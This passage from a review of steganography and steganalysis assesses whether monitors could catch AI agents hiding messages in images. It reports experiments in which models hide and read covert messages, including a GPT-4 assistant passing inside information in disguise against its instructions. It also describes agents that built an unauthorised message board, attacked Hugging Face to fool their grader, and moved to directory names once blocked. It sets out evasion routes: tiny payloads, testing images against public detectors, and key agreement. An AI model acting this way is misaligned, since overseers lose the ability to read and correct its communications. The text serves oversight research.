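Most of these networks were developed on the BOSS photographs, which came from a handful of cameras and which the organisers had all processed in the same way. Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas worried that detectors had become specialised in that collection, so they organised two contests with more varied pictures. The website *Alaska#2* (2020) describes both contests.

In the first contest, the winning detector, from Binghamton University, missed 25% of stego images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the runner-up missed 52%. The organisers also published the false-alarm rate at which each detector caught half of the stego images, a measure that Böhme lists as more suitable for surveillance. It was 0.71% for the winner and 5.86% for the runner-up, about eight times as high, although both detectors comfortably beat guessing. At a rate of 0.71%, the winning detector would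 wrongly flag about 61 screenshots a day from an honest agent that sends one every ten seconds.

The second contest, ALASKA2, ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with $25,000 in prizes. Its photographs came from more than 40 cameras, including smartphones. Contestants received 75,000 colour JPEG covers, each with three stego versions made by different adaptive methods, and had to rank 5,000 other images by how likely they were to contain a hidden message. The payload averaged 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient, but busy pictures carried more than smooth ones so that all the messages would be about equally hard to detect. Entries were scored with a version of the AUC that gives extra weight to low false-alarm rates, and a perfect score was 1.

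Nearly all the leading teams started from ordinary image classifiers. *ImageNet Pre-trained CNNs for JPEG Steganalysis* (Yousfi, Butora and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach of one prize-winning team, which took networks trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes and trained them further on covers and stego images. The best single network scored 0.9385 on the team's own test images, compared with 0.9227 for SRNet. The two tasks treat noise very differently, but Yousfi and colleagues suspect that the classifiers benefited from having seen so many textures. Adaptive methods hide their changes in texture, so a detector has to learn what each texture normally looks like.

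The classifiers still needed to keep the fine detail. Yousfi and colleagues varied the first stage of one network, MixNet-S, and measured the effect.

| First stage of the network | Score |
|---|---|
| Keeps the full resolution | 0.9353 |
| Halves the resolution by skipping positions | 0.9213 |
| Keeps the full resolution, then averages and halves it | 0.8445 |
| Halves the resolution, then averages and halves it again | 0.8046 |

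The second and third versions pass on pictures of the same size, so most of the loss between them comes from the averaging. In a later paper, *Improving EfficientNet for JPEG Steganalysis*, Yousfi, Butora and colleagues changed another family of classifiers to preserve the input resolution and again found a marked improvement.

Pretraining seems to help mainly when stego examples are scarce. On the data from the first contest, which had twice as many images per JPEG quality level, a pretrained network did about as well as SRNet. Both networks were also weak against an older method despite doing well against a newer one. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, SRNet missed 25% of the images made with nsF5, a method from 2007, but only about 5% of those made with the newer J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version of S-UNIWARD. A version of SRNet with a second branch that reads the JPEG coefficients directly missed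 only 3% of the nsF5 images.

### Twelve hiding methods and eight detectors

The hiding methods in these contests make small, calculated changes to a photograph. Many newer methods are neural networks in which one part learns to hide a payload and another learns to extract it. In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve recent methods, mostly of this kind, against eight detectors in a benchmark called SADBench.

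Earlier benchmarks mostly hid random bits, but Sun and colleagues hid content that a platform might want to block, because they also wanted to know whether it would still be usable when it arrived. Seven of the methods hid hateful memes, from a collection of 10,000, inside other pictures. Hiding a picture as large as its cover amounts to hiding 24 bits per pixel, sixty times the highest rate in the older experiments, although the receiver gets only a close copy. The other five methods hid text, drawn from 520 harmful instructions that researchers use to test language models. The covers were 7,200 photographs from ALASKA2 and a second collection of high-quality photographs, DIV2K.

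The eight detectors were the rich model with an ensemble classifier and seven neural networks, including XuNet, SRNet, StegNet and SiaStegNet. In the basic test, each detector trained on cover and stego images from one collection, with messages hidden by one method, and then classified new images of the same kind.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of stego images that the detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Half the images here carried a payload, so tossing a coin would score about 0.5, flagging every image 0.67 and flagging none 0. The table shows averages over the hiding methods.

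| Detector | Hidden pictures, ALASKA2 | Hidden text, ALASKA2 | Hidden pictures, DIV2K | Hidden text, DIV2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich model | 0.796 | 0.581 | 0.679 | 0.597 |
| XuNet | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.969 | 0.872 |
| SRNet | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.643 |
| StegNet | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.988 | 0.964 |
| SiaStegNet | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.967 |

The best networks detected hidden pictures even when the images carrying them looked almost unchanged. DeepMIH, the most successful method for hiding pictures, altered the ALASKA2 covers by 1.3 grey levels on average. The rich model classified DeepMIH's images correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, while SiaStegNet did so 99.9% of the time.

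Two of the text methods, HiDDeN and RoSteALS, were easy to detect and did not deliver a single instruction without errors. CLPSTNet delivered 98% of its instructions intact on ALASKA2, but SiaStegNet classified 98% of the images correctly. SteganoGAN was the hardest to detect. SiaStegNet classified 88% of its ALASKA2 images correctly, but a fifth of the instructions did not arrive intact.

SRNet's poor results seem to be due more to its training than to a limit of the network. It did no better than chance on DeepMIH and StegFormer, while the older and simpler XuNet correctly classified about 97% and 93% of the same images. SRNet is slow to train. Yousfi and colleagues trained it for hundreds of thousands of steps and found that, early on, it learned better when given each cover together with its stego version. Sun and colleagues, however, trained every detector in half an hour or less. Since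 many designers test their hiding methods against SRNet, some reports of undetectable images may be due only to a badly trained detector.

The perfect scores on CRoSS may not show that the networks can detect hidden messages. CRoSS is the only one of the twelve methods that uses a diffusion model to make a new picture instead of modifying the cover, and its pictures differed from the original photographs by 17 grey levels on average. A network could separate the two kinds of picture just by learning to tell generated pictures from photographs, as some detectors did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

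Most detectors needed 1.3 to 1.5 milliseconds per image on a single NVIDIA H100 processor, so one detector could check a day's 8,640 screenshots in about 13 seconds. Most methods for hiding pictures took 13.5 to 57 hours to train, and DeepMIH took 153. But an agent may not need to train anything if it uses a published model or one of the older methods. Sun and colleagues conclude that the defender's main difficulty is getting representative training images.

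### When the covers or the method change

Sun and colleagues then tested detectors on images unlike those they had trained on. Some of the results are in this table.

| Detector | What changed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet, trained on DS | Covers, from ALASKA2 to DIV2K | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| SiaStegNet, trained on CLPSTNet | Covers, from DIV2K to ALASKA2 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| StegNet, trained on RoSteALS | Covers, from ALASKA2 to DIV2K | 1.00 | 0.98 |
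| StegNet, trained on StegFormer | Method, to DeepMIH | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| SiaStegNet, trained on HiDDeN | Method, to CLPSTNet | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| XuNet, trained on CRoSS | Method, to HiNet | 1.00 | 0.88 |

An F1 score of 0.03 means the detector caught only 1.5% to 3% of the stego images. After training on HiDDeN, SiaStegNet scored 0.00 on each of the other three text methods. Detectors trained on hidden pictures and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, had average scores between 0.10 and 0.30.

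The failures varied widely between hiding methods. Detectors for PRIS and CRoSS did well on both cover collections, presumably because those methods leave strong traces that look the same in any photograph. For DS, detectors trained on ALASKA2 failed on DIV2K, and for HiNet, several detectors trained on DIV2K failed on ALASKA2. StegNet scored 0.01 on CRoSS after training on StegFormer, although every network trained on CRoSS detected its images easily. The networks evidently learn the traces of one method and do not flag images that are unusual in other ways.

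These scores may exaggerate the loss somewhat, because they depend on a threshold set for the old images. If the scores of covers and stego images both fall below that threshold, the detector flags nothing, even though it may still rank stego images above covers. An overseer could use traffic known to be innocent to set a new threshold. The AUC would show how much this helps, but Sun and colleagues report it only for the matched tests.

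Another option is to train a detector for each known hiding method and flag an image if any detector flags it. Sun and colleagues expect this to cover more methods but not to solve the problem of unknown ones. False alarms would also add up. Twelve detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of covers could together wrongly flag up to 12%.

New covers affected the hiding methods less. DeepMIH hid and recovered pictures about as well on the unfamiliar collection as on its own, and CLPSTNet still delivered between 86% and 98% of its instructions. New payloads had a larger effect on text hiding. With a different set of harmful instructions, CLPSTNet delivered 38% without errors, and the best method, FNNS, delivered 49%. A sender who needs exact wording may therefore also need training data that resembles its messages.

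To test whether payloads would survive sharing, Sun and colleagues uploaded ten DeepMIH images with harmless payloads to each of X, Instagram and Facebook, then downloaded them. They could recover the hidden pictures from X and Instagram, which apparently did not compress the files further, but Facebook's compression destroyed every payload. After they retrained the hiding network to withstand that kind of processing, a rough version of the hidden picture survived, with an average error of 16 grey levels instead of 73. Ten images per platform are too few to show how reliable a platform is, and its processing may change at any time. In separate laboratory tests, saving the images as JPEG files or shrinking and re-enlarging them left none of the text messages intact.

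### Remedies for cover-source mismatch

A detector that fails on new covers suffers from cover-source mismatch, which had already troubled the contestants in BOSS. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) gives typical causes, such as a different camera, a different resolution, compression or an enhancement filter. It calls the corresponding problem with payloads stego-source mismatch. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) lists a different embedding algorithm or payload length as causes of stego-source mismatch.

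Both problems can occur together. *H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Based on CU Block Structure Gradients and IPM Mapping* (2026) trained video detectors on high-resolution clips that used two hiding methods and tested them on low-resolution clips that used two others. Two of the existing detectors performed close to chance in most cases, although the paper's own detector performed better.

Photo editing shows how much a detector depends on the covers it was trained on. When a camera's sensor records an image, the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent. Denoising averages neighbouring pixels, which makes their noise similar, while sharpening exaggerates the differences. A detector trained on unedited photographs learns how a payload disturbs the original noise, so it is less accurate on edited ones. In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues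 (2026) measured this loss of accuracy as regret, the error rate of a detector trained on the wrong source minus that of a detector trained on the right one. A simple denoising filter produced a regret of 50 percentage points, which left the detector no better than chance, and sharpening produced a regret of 27 points.

There are two established remedies. One is to train the detector on a mixture of many sources and hope that it learns what they have in common. The other is to keep a collection of sources and choose the one closest to the suspect images, either for the whole set or for each image separately. Both fail if none of the available sources resembles the suspect images, and even a small error in the assumed JPEG quality can make detection considerably worse.

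Their own remedy, TADA, creates training images whose noise resembles that of the suspect images. It starts with raw photographs that contain no payload and applies an adjustable filter that stands in for whatever editing the suspect images went through. It then compresses the results with the suspect images' JPEG settings, which anyone can read from the files. Next, it removes the visible content from both sets and adjusts the filter until the remaining noise varies between neighbouring pixels in the same way in both. The analyst can then hide payloads in the adjusted photographs and train a detector on them.

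Abecidan and colleagues tested the remedies on pictures by three Flickr users, each with a different camera, without knowing how the users had edited them. TADA received 500 unlabelled images from each user. A detector trained on the right source had an error rate of 1% to 3%. The figures below are percentage points added to that error rate.

| Training source | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
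| Raw photographs with only the JPEG settings matched | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Closest source for the whole set | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| Closest source for each image | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| TADA, half of the suspect images with payloads | 8 | 7 | 26 |

TADA was the most consistent, but its error rate on the Canon pictures was still about 27%. The results were similar when none or all of the 500 images carried payloads, because TADA measures noise only in patches where the hiding method is unlikely to make changes. The analyst therefore had to know the hiding method. The analyst also knew the payload size, which was large at one bit per non-zero coefficient, and every image set came from a single camera and editing process. The detectors were simple classifiers that used hand-made features, so neural networks might gain more or less from the same treatment.

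Butora, Yousfi and Fridrich (2021) propose that an analyst who has covers from the target source first train a network on a large collection of images from other sources, then refine it on the target source. The refined network did at least as well as one trained only on the target source, and refining was much faster than training from scratch. Networks pretrained on JPEG images were also a good starting point for uncompressed images.

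An overseer of AI agents may be well placed to use this approach. If the agents' screenshots come from a known browser and their charts from a known plotting program, the overseer can run the same software to produce as many covers as needed. The source of pictures that agents collect from the web is usually unknown. In such cases, *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* suggests that the best solution may be to detect the mismatch and refuse to give a verdict. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* looks for signs of an unreliable classifier across a set of images from one suspicious source, which would suit an overseer who sees all of an agent's traffic.

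### Charts, generated pictures and small payloads

Most of this evidence comes from photographs. *VisGuard* (2025), which presents a method for hiding data in images of charts and other visualisations, reports one of the few tests on images closer to those agents exchange. Three detectors, including XuNet, identified its images less accurately than those of rival methods. But the detectors had been trained on greyscale photographs with data hidden by S-UNIWARD and another adaptive method, so neither the covers nor the hiding method matched their training data. Accuracy near 50% under those conditions is weak evidence of how well a detector trained on charts could do. Against one rival method, a detector's accuracy was still 39 percentage points above chance, which suggests that even a poorly matched detector can detect cruder methods.

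Tests on generated pictures raise similar doubts. *Style as Cover* reports that SiaStegNet was right about only 51.0% of its restyled pictures and SRNet about 51.5%, and that more training pairs made little difference. SiaStegNet's failure carries more weight than SRNet's because in SADBench it reached at least 92% accuracy on every method that hides one picture in another. However, the detectors in *Style as Cover* may not have seen enough examples. Their accuracy on most of the competing methods in the same test was only somewhere above 60%, and it was still rising as the number of training pairs grew.

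In *StegGNN* (2026), SRNet needed at least 100 pairs of cover and stego images to exceed 95% accuracy on the paper's own hiding method. A warden who obtains the hiding program can make that many pairs in minutes. *StegGNN* describes the requirement as an obstacle for the warden, which it would be if he had to collect the pairs from real senders, who don't hand over their covers.

Even with the right training images, a test like SADBench can't show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough for routine monitoring. Half of its test images carry payloads, and the ALASKA2 test set came from only 1,440 photographs. A detector that wrongly flags none of 1,440 covers could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.2%, which would mean about 17 false alarms a day for the agent that sends a screenshot every ten seconds. Measuring a rate of one in a million would take several million covers. The 2013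 position paper *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World* conceded that most published results, including those of its own authors, held only "in laboratory conditions".

In SADBench, Sun and colleagues also assume that the sender does not know the detector, its training data or its threshold. But several of the detectors are public, so an agent with a copy could check each image before sending it. None of the twelve methods has a security proof, so the detectors' high scores do not apply to schemes that have one, such as the sign-flipping scheme by Bauer and colleagues.

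Payload size matters just as much. When Sun and colleagues reduced the size of the hidden pictures, the smallest still amounted to 0.375 bits per pixel. A ten-byte coordination signal in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels would need only about 0.0003 bits per pixel. The text payloads were much shorter than the hidden pictures, but the networks that hid them altered the whole image. CLPSTNet, which altered the ALASKA2 images least, changed each pixel value by an average of 1.05 grey levels, about twice as much as overwriting every least significant bit would. An agent that hid ten bytes by changing about six pixel values by one level each would leave a far weaker trace than any these detectors learned to find.

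## Experiments in which AI models hide and read messages

People designed nearly all the hiding methods discussed so far, but AI models can also come up with their own. In an early case, this happened by accident during training.

### A map that remembered the photograph

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a model that converts one kind of picture into another. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. CycleGAN contains two networks that learn together: F turns a photograph into a map, and G turns a map into a photograph. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell the results from real maps and real photographs, and training penalises F and G when they succeed. Training also penalises any difference between an original and the version that comes back after a round trip. For a photograph x and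 a map y, this second penalty is

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where the bars measure how far apart two images are.

F was meant to use the map's visible roads and buildings to carry the information G needed. But a map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so many photographs fit the same map. G still rebuilt the photographs almost perfectly. In one case, it reproduced every dot in a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed only solid grey there.

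Chu and colleagues found the missing information by strengthening the map's local contrast, which revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty. A real map lacked this pattern. They then added random noise to maps made from 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of only three grey levels did nearly the maximum damage to the rebuilt photographs, while noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did very little. Saving the map as a JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. F had therefore put most of the information in a faint, fine-grained signal, much like those that classical steganalysis is designed to detect.

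In the prisoners' problem, F would be the sender, G the receiver and the discriminator for maps the warden. Nobody asked for a hidden channel, but F lost points when its maps looked wrong and when G could not rebuild the photograph, and a signal that the discriminator overlooked let F avoid both penalties. This is the incentive that Motwani and colleagues describe, though nobody would say that this system wanted to deceive.

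The warden's failure is more worrying. The discriminator had trained on these pictures, yet it missed a pattern that a standard contrast filter exposed. Its output was part of the training penalty, so F learned to produce images that it would pass. An overseer who penalised agents with a steganalysis score during training might get the same result, and would be wise to keep a second detector out of the training altogether.

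The code was also partly private to the pair. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph of a field and recorded how the map changed, then did the same with a tree in a different place. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. When they added one of the changes to an unrelated map, G did not reliably draw a tree. An overseer with only the map could notice the signal but would need G to read it. As training went on, a smaller and smaller signal was enough to make G produce a chosen photograph, which suggests that such a pair may become harder to detect over time.

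Street maps are as bad as charts for hiding messages, so a statistical detector would probably have worked well here. Chu and colleagues instead proposed giving the map an extra channel where F could store the information openly.

### Language models and a shared paragraph

Motwani and colleagues tested whether language models can hide messages on request. Their experiments used only text, but they are relevant to images because they measured abilities that any hidden exchange requires, such as agreeing on a code.

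The main test follows the prisoners' problem. One copy of a model receives a secret word and hides it in a short passage. A second copy tries to recover the word, and a third copy, the overseer, intercepts the passage and tries to do the same. The sender and receiver, but not the overseer, have a paragraph from a Wikipedia article written in December 2023, after the models' training. A run succeeds if the receiver finds the word and the overseer does not.

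| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 26% |

The larger Llama model did slightly worse than the smaller one, so a difference of a few points means little, but the overall rise is clearer. It occurred even though the overseer improved along with the other two copies, and Motwani and colleagues conclude that progress may favour the colluders even against an equally capable overseer.

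The shared paragraph seems to matter a great deal. Motwani and colleagues also ran an older OpenAI test in which the receiver and the overseer were the same model with the same information, and the success rate was below 10%. They argue that even this figure is misleading, since the overseer did worse than the receiver only because it first had to decide whether there was a message. A real overseer can simply assume there is one, which would put it in the same position as the receiver. On this view, secrecy depends on the two agents knowing something the overseer doesn't, such as a key.

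Without communicating, copies of GPT-4 could agree on a simple code fairly often but on an elaborate one only occasionally. When asked to pick the same number from a list, two models matched about half the time. Copies of GPT-4 named the same simple encoding scheme in 56% of runs at a temperature of 1 and 40% at a temperature of 0 (temperature controls how random a model's choices are). They agreed on a scheme with several steps in only 16% and 20% of runs, respectively. When they had to write matching code, the figures were 22% and 40%. Agreement didn't consistently rise or fall with temperature, and the differences between the two settings are weak evidence of any effect.

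GPT-4's ability to carry out a scheme also varied. Without tools, it encoded and decoded text correctly 92% of the time in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and 54% of the time with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It never managed modern encryption without tools, but with a Python interpreter it could encrypt a message and generate its own key.

Motwani and colleagues also had GPT-4 write out couplings, the tables used to hide messages with perfect security. It produced valid couplings for up to about ten options on each side, but found the best one, with the lowest joint entropy, only for two options. For three, the lowest possible joint entropy was 1.5 bits and GPT-4's table had 2.0, so the sender could hide half a bit less per step, with no loss of security. A greater obstacle was that the method requires a model's exact next-word probabilities,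 which GPT-4 could imitate only in toy examples.

One of their case studies tested whether a model was willing to hide information, as well as whether it could. GPT-4 played an investment assistant that had inside information, instructions not to share it and a warning that an overseer would read its output. It refused to give the user advice based on that information until the two shared some knowledge that the overseer seemed to lack. It then passed on the information in disguised form, despite its instructions. This was a single scenario that the researchers had arranged to make collusion attractive.

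### How far newer models have moved

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues judged that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from the models of the time. Experiments in 2026 have made that judgement dated. Some found that agents with access to tools can build strong schemes for hiding messages, and others found that a pair of agents can form a private code through repeated play. Both findings concern text, and neither includes a detection rate for images.

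Claims about GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, are also disputed. The essay *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that several claims in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, are unjustified, including claims that Astra is unable to do steganography. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Similarly, a model's failure to hide a message in one format reveals little about whether it could do so in others. Astra can both write and read hidden messages in drawings when someone asks it to.

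### Fifty drawings

The evidence on drawings comes mostly from Kezin and colleagues, who produced the night scene described earlier, with a sentence hidden in its stars. They gave Fable 5.1, at its maximum reasoning effort, fifty short messages to hide in ordinary-looking pictures. The model draws by writing instructions, so it controls the height, tilt and colour of everything in the scene. New instances of the model then tried to read the messages from screenshots alone, without the drawing instructions or a scheme agreed on in advance.

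Kezin and colleagues sorted the fifty pictures into five families, and in every family a separate visible element stands for each letter. In 33 pictures, the element's height gives the letter. Twenty-three of those show a city skyline at night, with one building per letter and a moon and stars that encode nothing. Other pictures use the tilt or colour of objects. Astra instead tended to use Morse code and acrostics, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*.

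The new instances of Fable 5.1 recovered 39 of the 50 messages, or 78%, and Astra recovered 44, or 88%. With so few pictures, the true rates could be from about 65% to 87% for Fable 5.1 and from 76% to 94% for Astra, so Astra's lead may be due to chance. Dellinger doesn't make it entirely clear whether Astra read Fable 5.1's drawings or its own. If it read Fable 5.1's, as the article's headline suggests, an overseer would not need to run the same model as the agents to read their hidden messages.

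These rates are much higher than the 56% of runs in which two copies of GPT-4 named the same simple scheme. Two or more years of progress presumably explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differ. The GPT-4 copies had to choose a scheme without seeing each other's choice, while a model reading a drawing can try one interpretation after another until it finds words. It fails when the relevant detail is hard to see or measure. Kezin and colleagues show one example from each of the five families, and the new instance could read all but one, which encoded its letters in the exact numerical values of the fill colours.

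An overseer's model can try interpretations as well as the receiver can. If both are separate copies of Fable 5.1 that each read 78% of the pictures, and their failures are independent, the receiver would read a picture that the overseer missed in 17% of cases (0.78 × 0.22). The real share is probably lower, because two copies will tend to fail on the same pictures. Without a shared secret, Fable 5.1 could hide messages from a person glancing at a skyline, but rarely from another copy of itself that was looking for them.

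The readers, though, had instructions to look for a hidden message and could use Python to measure the picture. Dellinger reports that when one user of the social network X showed the night scene to Fable 5.1 and Astra, neither model found the sentence until the user gave rather leading prompts. An overseer who only asks a model to describe each picture, or to flag anything dangerous, should therefore expect a much lower rate than 78%.

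### What a statistical detector could find in the stars

Detectors built for pixel noise can find almost no evidence of a message in a drawing where the heights of buildings stand for letters. If a roof moves up by five pixels, a high-pass filter's response to that edge moves with it, and the sides of the building become slightly longer edges. The overall counts of residuals barely change, and a detector can't use them to distinguish a building that stands for a K from one that is simply tall. This is an inference from how the detectors work, and no published error rate on such drawings confirms it. A network trained on photographs would also be unreliable on these drawings because of cover-source mismatch.

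But a detector can still use statistics to expose a content-level code if it measures objects instead of pixels. Bryan Chan, one of the researchers, described the rule behind the night scene in a post that Dellinger reproduces. The scene has 40 stars, one for each letter or space. A star at height 30, measured downwards, stands for a space, 35 for an A, 40 for a B, and so on in steps of five.

The most obvious trace is that all 40 stars fall on multiples of five. If an innocent picture were equally likely to place a star at any whole number, the chance of this would be about 1 in 10^28. But a model that writes drawing instructions may tend to use round numbers anyway, so many innocent drawings could show the same pattern.

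Repeated heights are better evidence. Forty stars form 780 pairs. If each star's height were a random choice among the 27 available, about 29 pairs would share a height, with a standard deviation of about five. The hidden sentence produces 56 matching pairs, about five standard deviations more than expected, because some letters are far more common than others in English. Its six spaces, five Es and five Os alone account for 35 of those pairs. Codebreakers have long used this kind of count on written ciphers. The overseer can make the count without knowing which height stands for which letter, so the result would be the same if the agents had privately scrambled the alphabet.

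The test is weak on short messages, since five letters offer only ten pairs to compare, and on encrypted ones, which use all values about equally often. Drawings without hidden messages can also repeat heights, for example in a row of identical houses, so an overseer would have to compare suspect drawings with ordinary ones by the same model, which are easy to produce in any number. With enough of these drawings, a neural network could learn such regularities by itself. But it might be as narrow as the detectors in SADBench, and a network that had learned to check skylines could easily miss a message hidden in the tilt of trees.

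Access to the drawing instructions would give the overseer exact values instead of measurements from a screenshot, but the instructions can also hide data. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security analyses, points out that the coordinates in a vector image can carry data without visibly changing the picture. An observer who knows the method can at least detect that data is hidden there, because the shapes have an unusual structure. The readers in Kezin and colleagues' work saw only the finished picture, so the codes they read must have been visible in it.

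### Can a language model serve as the detector?

A language model normally inspects a picture through an encoder, which converts the image into lists of numbers the model can process. The encoder has to preserve information that helps describe the picture, and a change of one grey level rarely helps. A model may therefore recognize a skyline but fail to detect a message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values.

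An AI model can bypass its image encoder by reading the file directly. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) wrote the colour values of a small picture of a playing card into a text file as a row of 45,000 numbers. The file did not give the picture's width, so nothing marked where one line of pixels ended and the next began. They asked Astra what the file was and allowed it to use only the tool for reading the file. Astra recognised image data and, when asked what the image might be, correctly guessed a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It gave the same answer when they narrowed the picture from 100 pixels to 94, so it probably had not assumed a round number for the width.

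This is impressive perception but weak evidence about steganalysis. The result concerns one card, whose picture came from Wikipedia and may well have been in Astra's training data. Recognising a card requires only large differences, such as black marks on a white background. A scattered payload shifts some of the 45,000 numbers by one, and detecting it depends on counts over the whole file. A model with Python can compute those counts exactly by running the chi-square test or a trained network, so there is little reason to have it judge them unaided.

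Eam and Skye are more concerned about what the result means for monitoring. They see it as evidence that models like Astra can do a good deal of encoding and decoding internally, where an overseer has no record of the steps. The models that read the messages in Kezin and colleagues' experiment could use Python, and the commands a receiving agent runs to measure 40 stars would look strange in its log. An agent that could read the stars without Python would leave no such commands in the log.

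False alarms are the least explored part of the problem. The scores of 39 and 44 out of 50 count messages recovered from pictures that contained one. An overseer also needs to know how often the same model reports a message in an ordinary skyline or in random noise. Models can find things that aren't there. In one of Motwani and colleagues' examples, the sender hid the word "jellyfish" in a passage about a musician called Bou. The overseer, also GPT-4, said the hidden word was "Bou" and explained that the first letters of four song titles spelled it out, although the titles start with S, C, B and O.

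The overseer's prompt had stated that the passage contained a hidden word, which left little room to answer that there was none. The wording of a prompt thus works somewhat like a detector's threshold. A model can miss hidden messages when the question is neutral, as happened with the night scene on X, and can invent them when the prompt insists that they exist. A fair test would use the same prompt on pictures with and without messages. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 pictures without messages and no false alarms on any of them.

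An invented reading is easier to check than a neural network's unexplained score. The overseer can require the model to give the rule it used, then run a short program that applies the rule to the picture. The reading "Bou" would have failed this check.

A rule that produces readable text is strong evidence of a hidden message if the text is long enough. A ten-byte signal corresponds to about 17 letters. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, while English carries perhaps 2 bits per letter in text this short. The share of random 17-letter strings that read as English is therefore about 2^(−2.7 × 17), or one in 7 × 10^13. A model could try a million rules on a skyline image with no hidden message and still have almost no chance of finding a sentence.

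Short words can appear by chance. Roughly 4,000 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings are English words, so four buildings with no hidden message will spell one about once in 114 cases, and a model that tries ten decoding rules will find a word in about one picture in eleven. A single word may be enough for two agents that have agreed on what to do when they see it. They could even agree that a tall tower on the left means yes, which would leave no letters for an overseer's model to find.

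## What has been seen in deployed systems

Evidence from deployed systems comes mostly from accidents and security investigations, so it is patchier than evidence from experiments. AI agents have coordinated through channels nobody gave them, and some have used images to move stolen data. People have hidden malicious software in images for more than a decade. No published investigation describes a case in which one agent hid a message for another in an image, but investigators might well have missed one.

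### The Hugging Face message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. But the agents installed software packages from a shared server, where each could see traces of what the others were doing.

About 1,200 agents turned this server into a message board, and around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation and counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

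The practice had started during training two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Other agents found such notes and added their own. In July, most of the agents that used the board were stuck. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the board were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, so that they could fool it. This fits Motwani and colleagues' argument that agents may collude when doing so raises their score.

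The board was unauthorised, but it did not use steganography. The messages were mostly abbreviated English in capital letters, and anyone with access to the server could read them. Agents even began each message with "zz", which METR believes they did to make it appear ahead of other entries in a listing.

OpenAI still took a long time to act. One of its teams noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a network alert to agents using the server as a message board, but decided that they did not need to stop the test. An outage on 4 July led to a security investigation, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible did not understand the board's significance. An alert finally exposed the agents' activity on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. In *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue,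 said he wasn't sure why leading AI companies did not analyse their agents' logs. For two months, the overseer's main problem was interpreting and acting on messages it could already see.

In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the agents' notes, and removed the shared password that agents had used to write them. Within days, agents found that they could still create directories and put their messages in the directory names. An overseer who blocks text channels should therefore expect agents to try any channels that remain open, which could include images.

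OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training in which agents were allowed to work together and learned that doing so helped. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning of a model from the same line of development and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant during training, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

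### Shared conventions and keys

The incident is also evidence on whether agents can agree on a code without meeting first. The first message on the main board was a cryptic request for ideas about one exercise. Agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, although METR thought other agents would struggle to understand this one out of context. METR suggests the agents implicitly shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours. A copy of the model used by an overseer would presumably have understood the messages just as quickly.

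On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents started to sign their messages cryptographically. METR found at least 19 agents that had published keys, and 429 signed messages. The agents used these keys only to prove who had written a message. But two parties can also use published keys to agree on a secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out. Most provably secure schemes for hiding messages in images require such a secret. Agents that can post to each other openly may therefore be able to set up a hidden channel even if the overseer reads every post.

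Some of the agents' material is already unreadable to outsiders. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, examines two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data. HiddenLayer listed 544 objects and retrieved 510. The agents had consistently encrypted the secrets they collected but had left most of their status messages unencrypted. HiddenLayer could see the encrypted files and when the agents had uploaded them, but could not read a significant portion of what it recovered.

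### What the images carried

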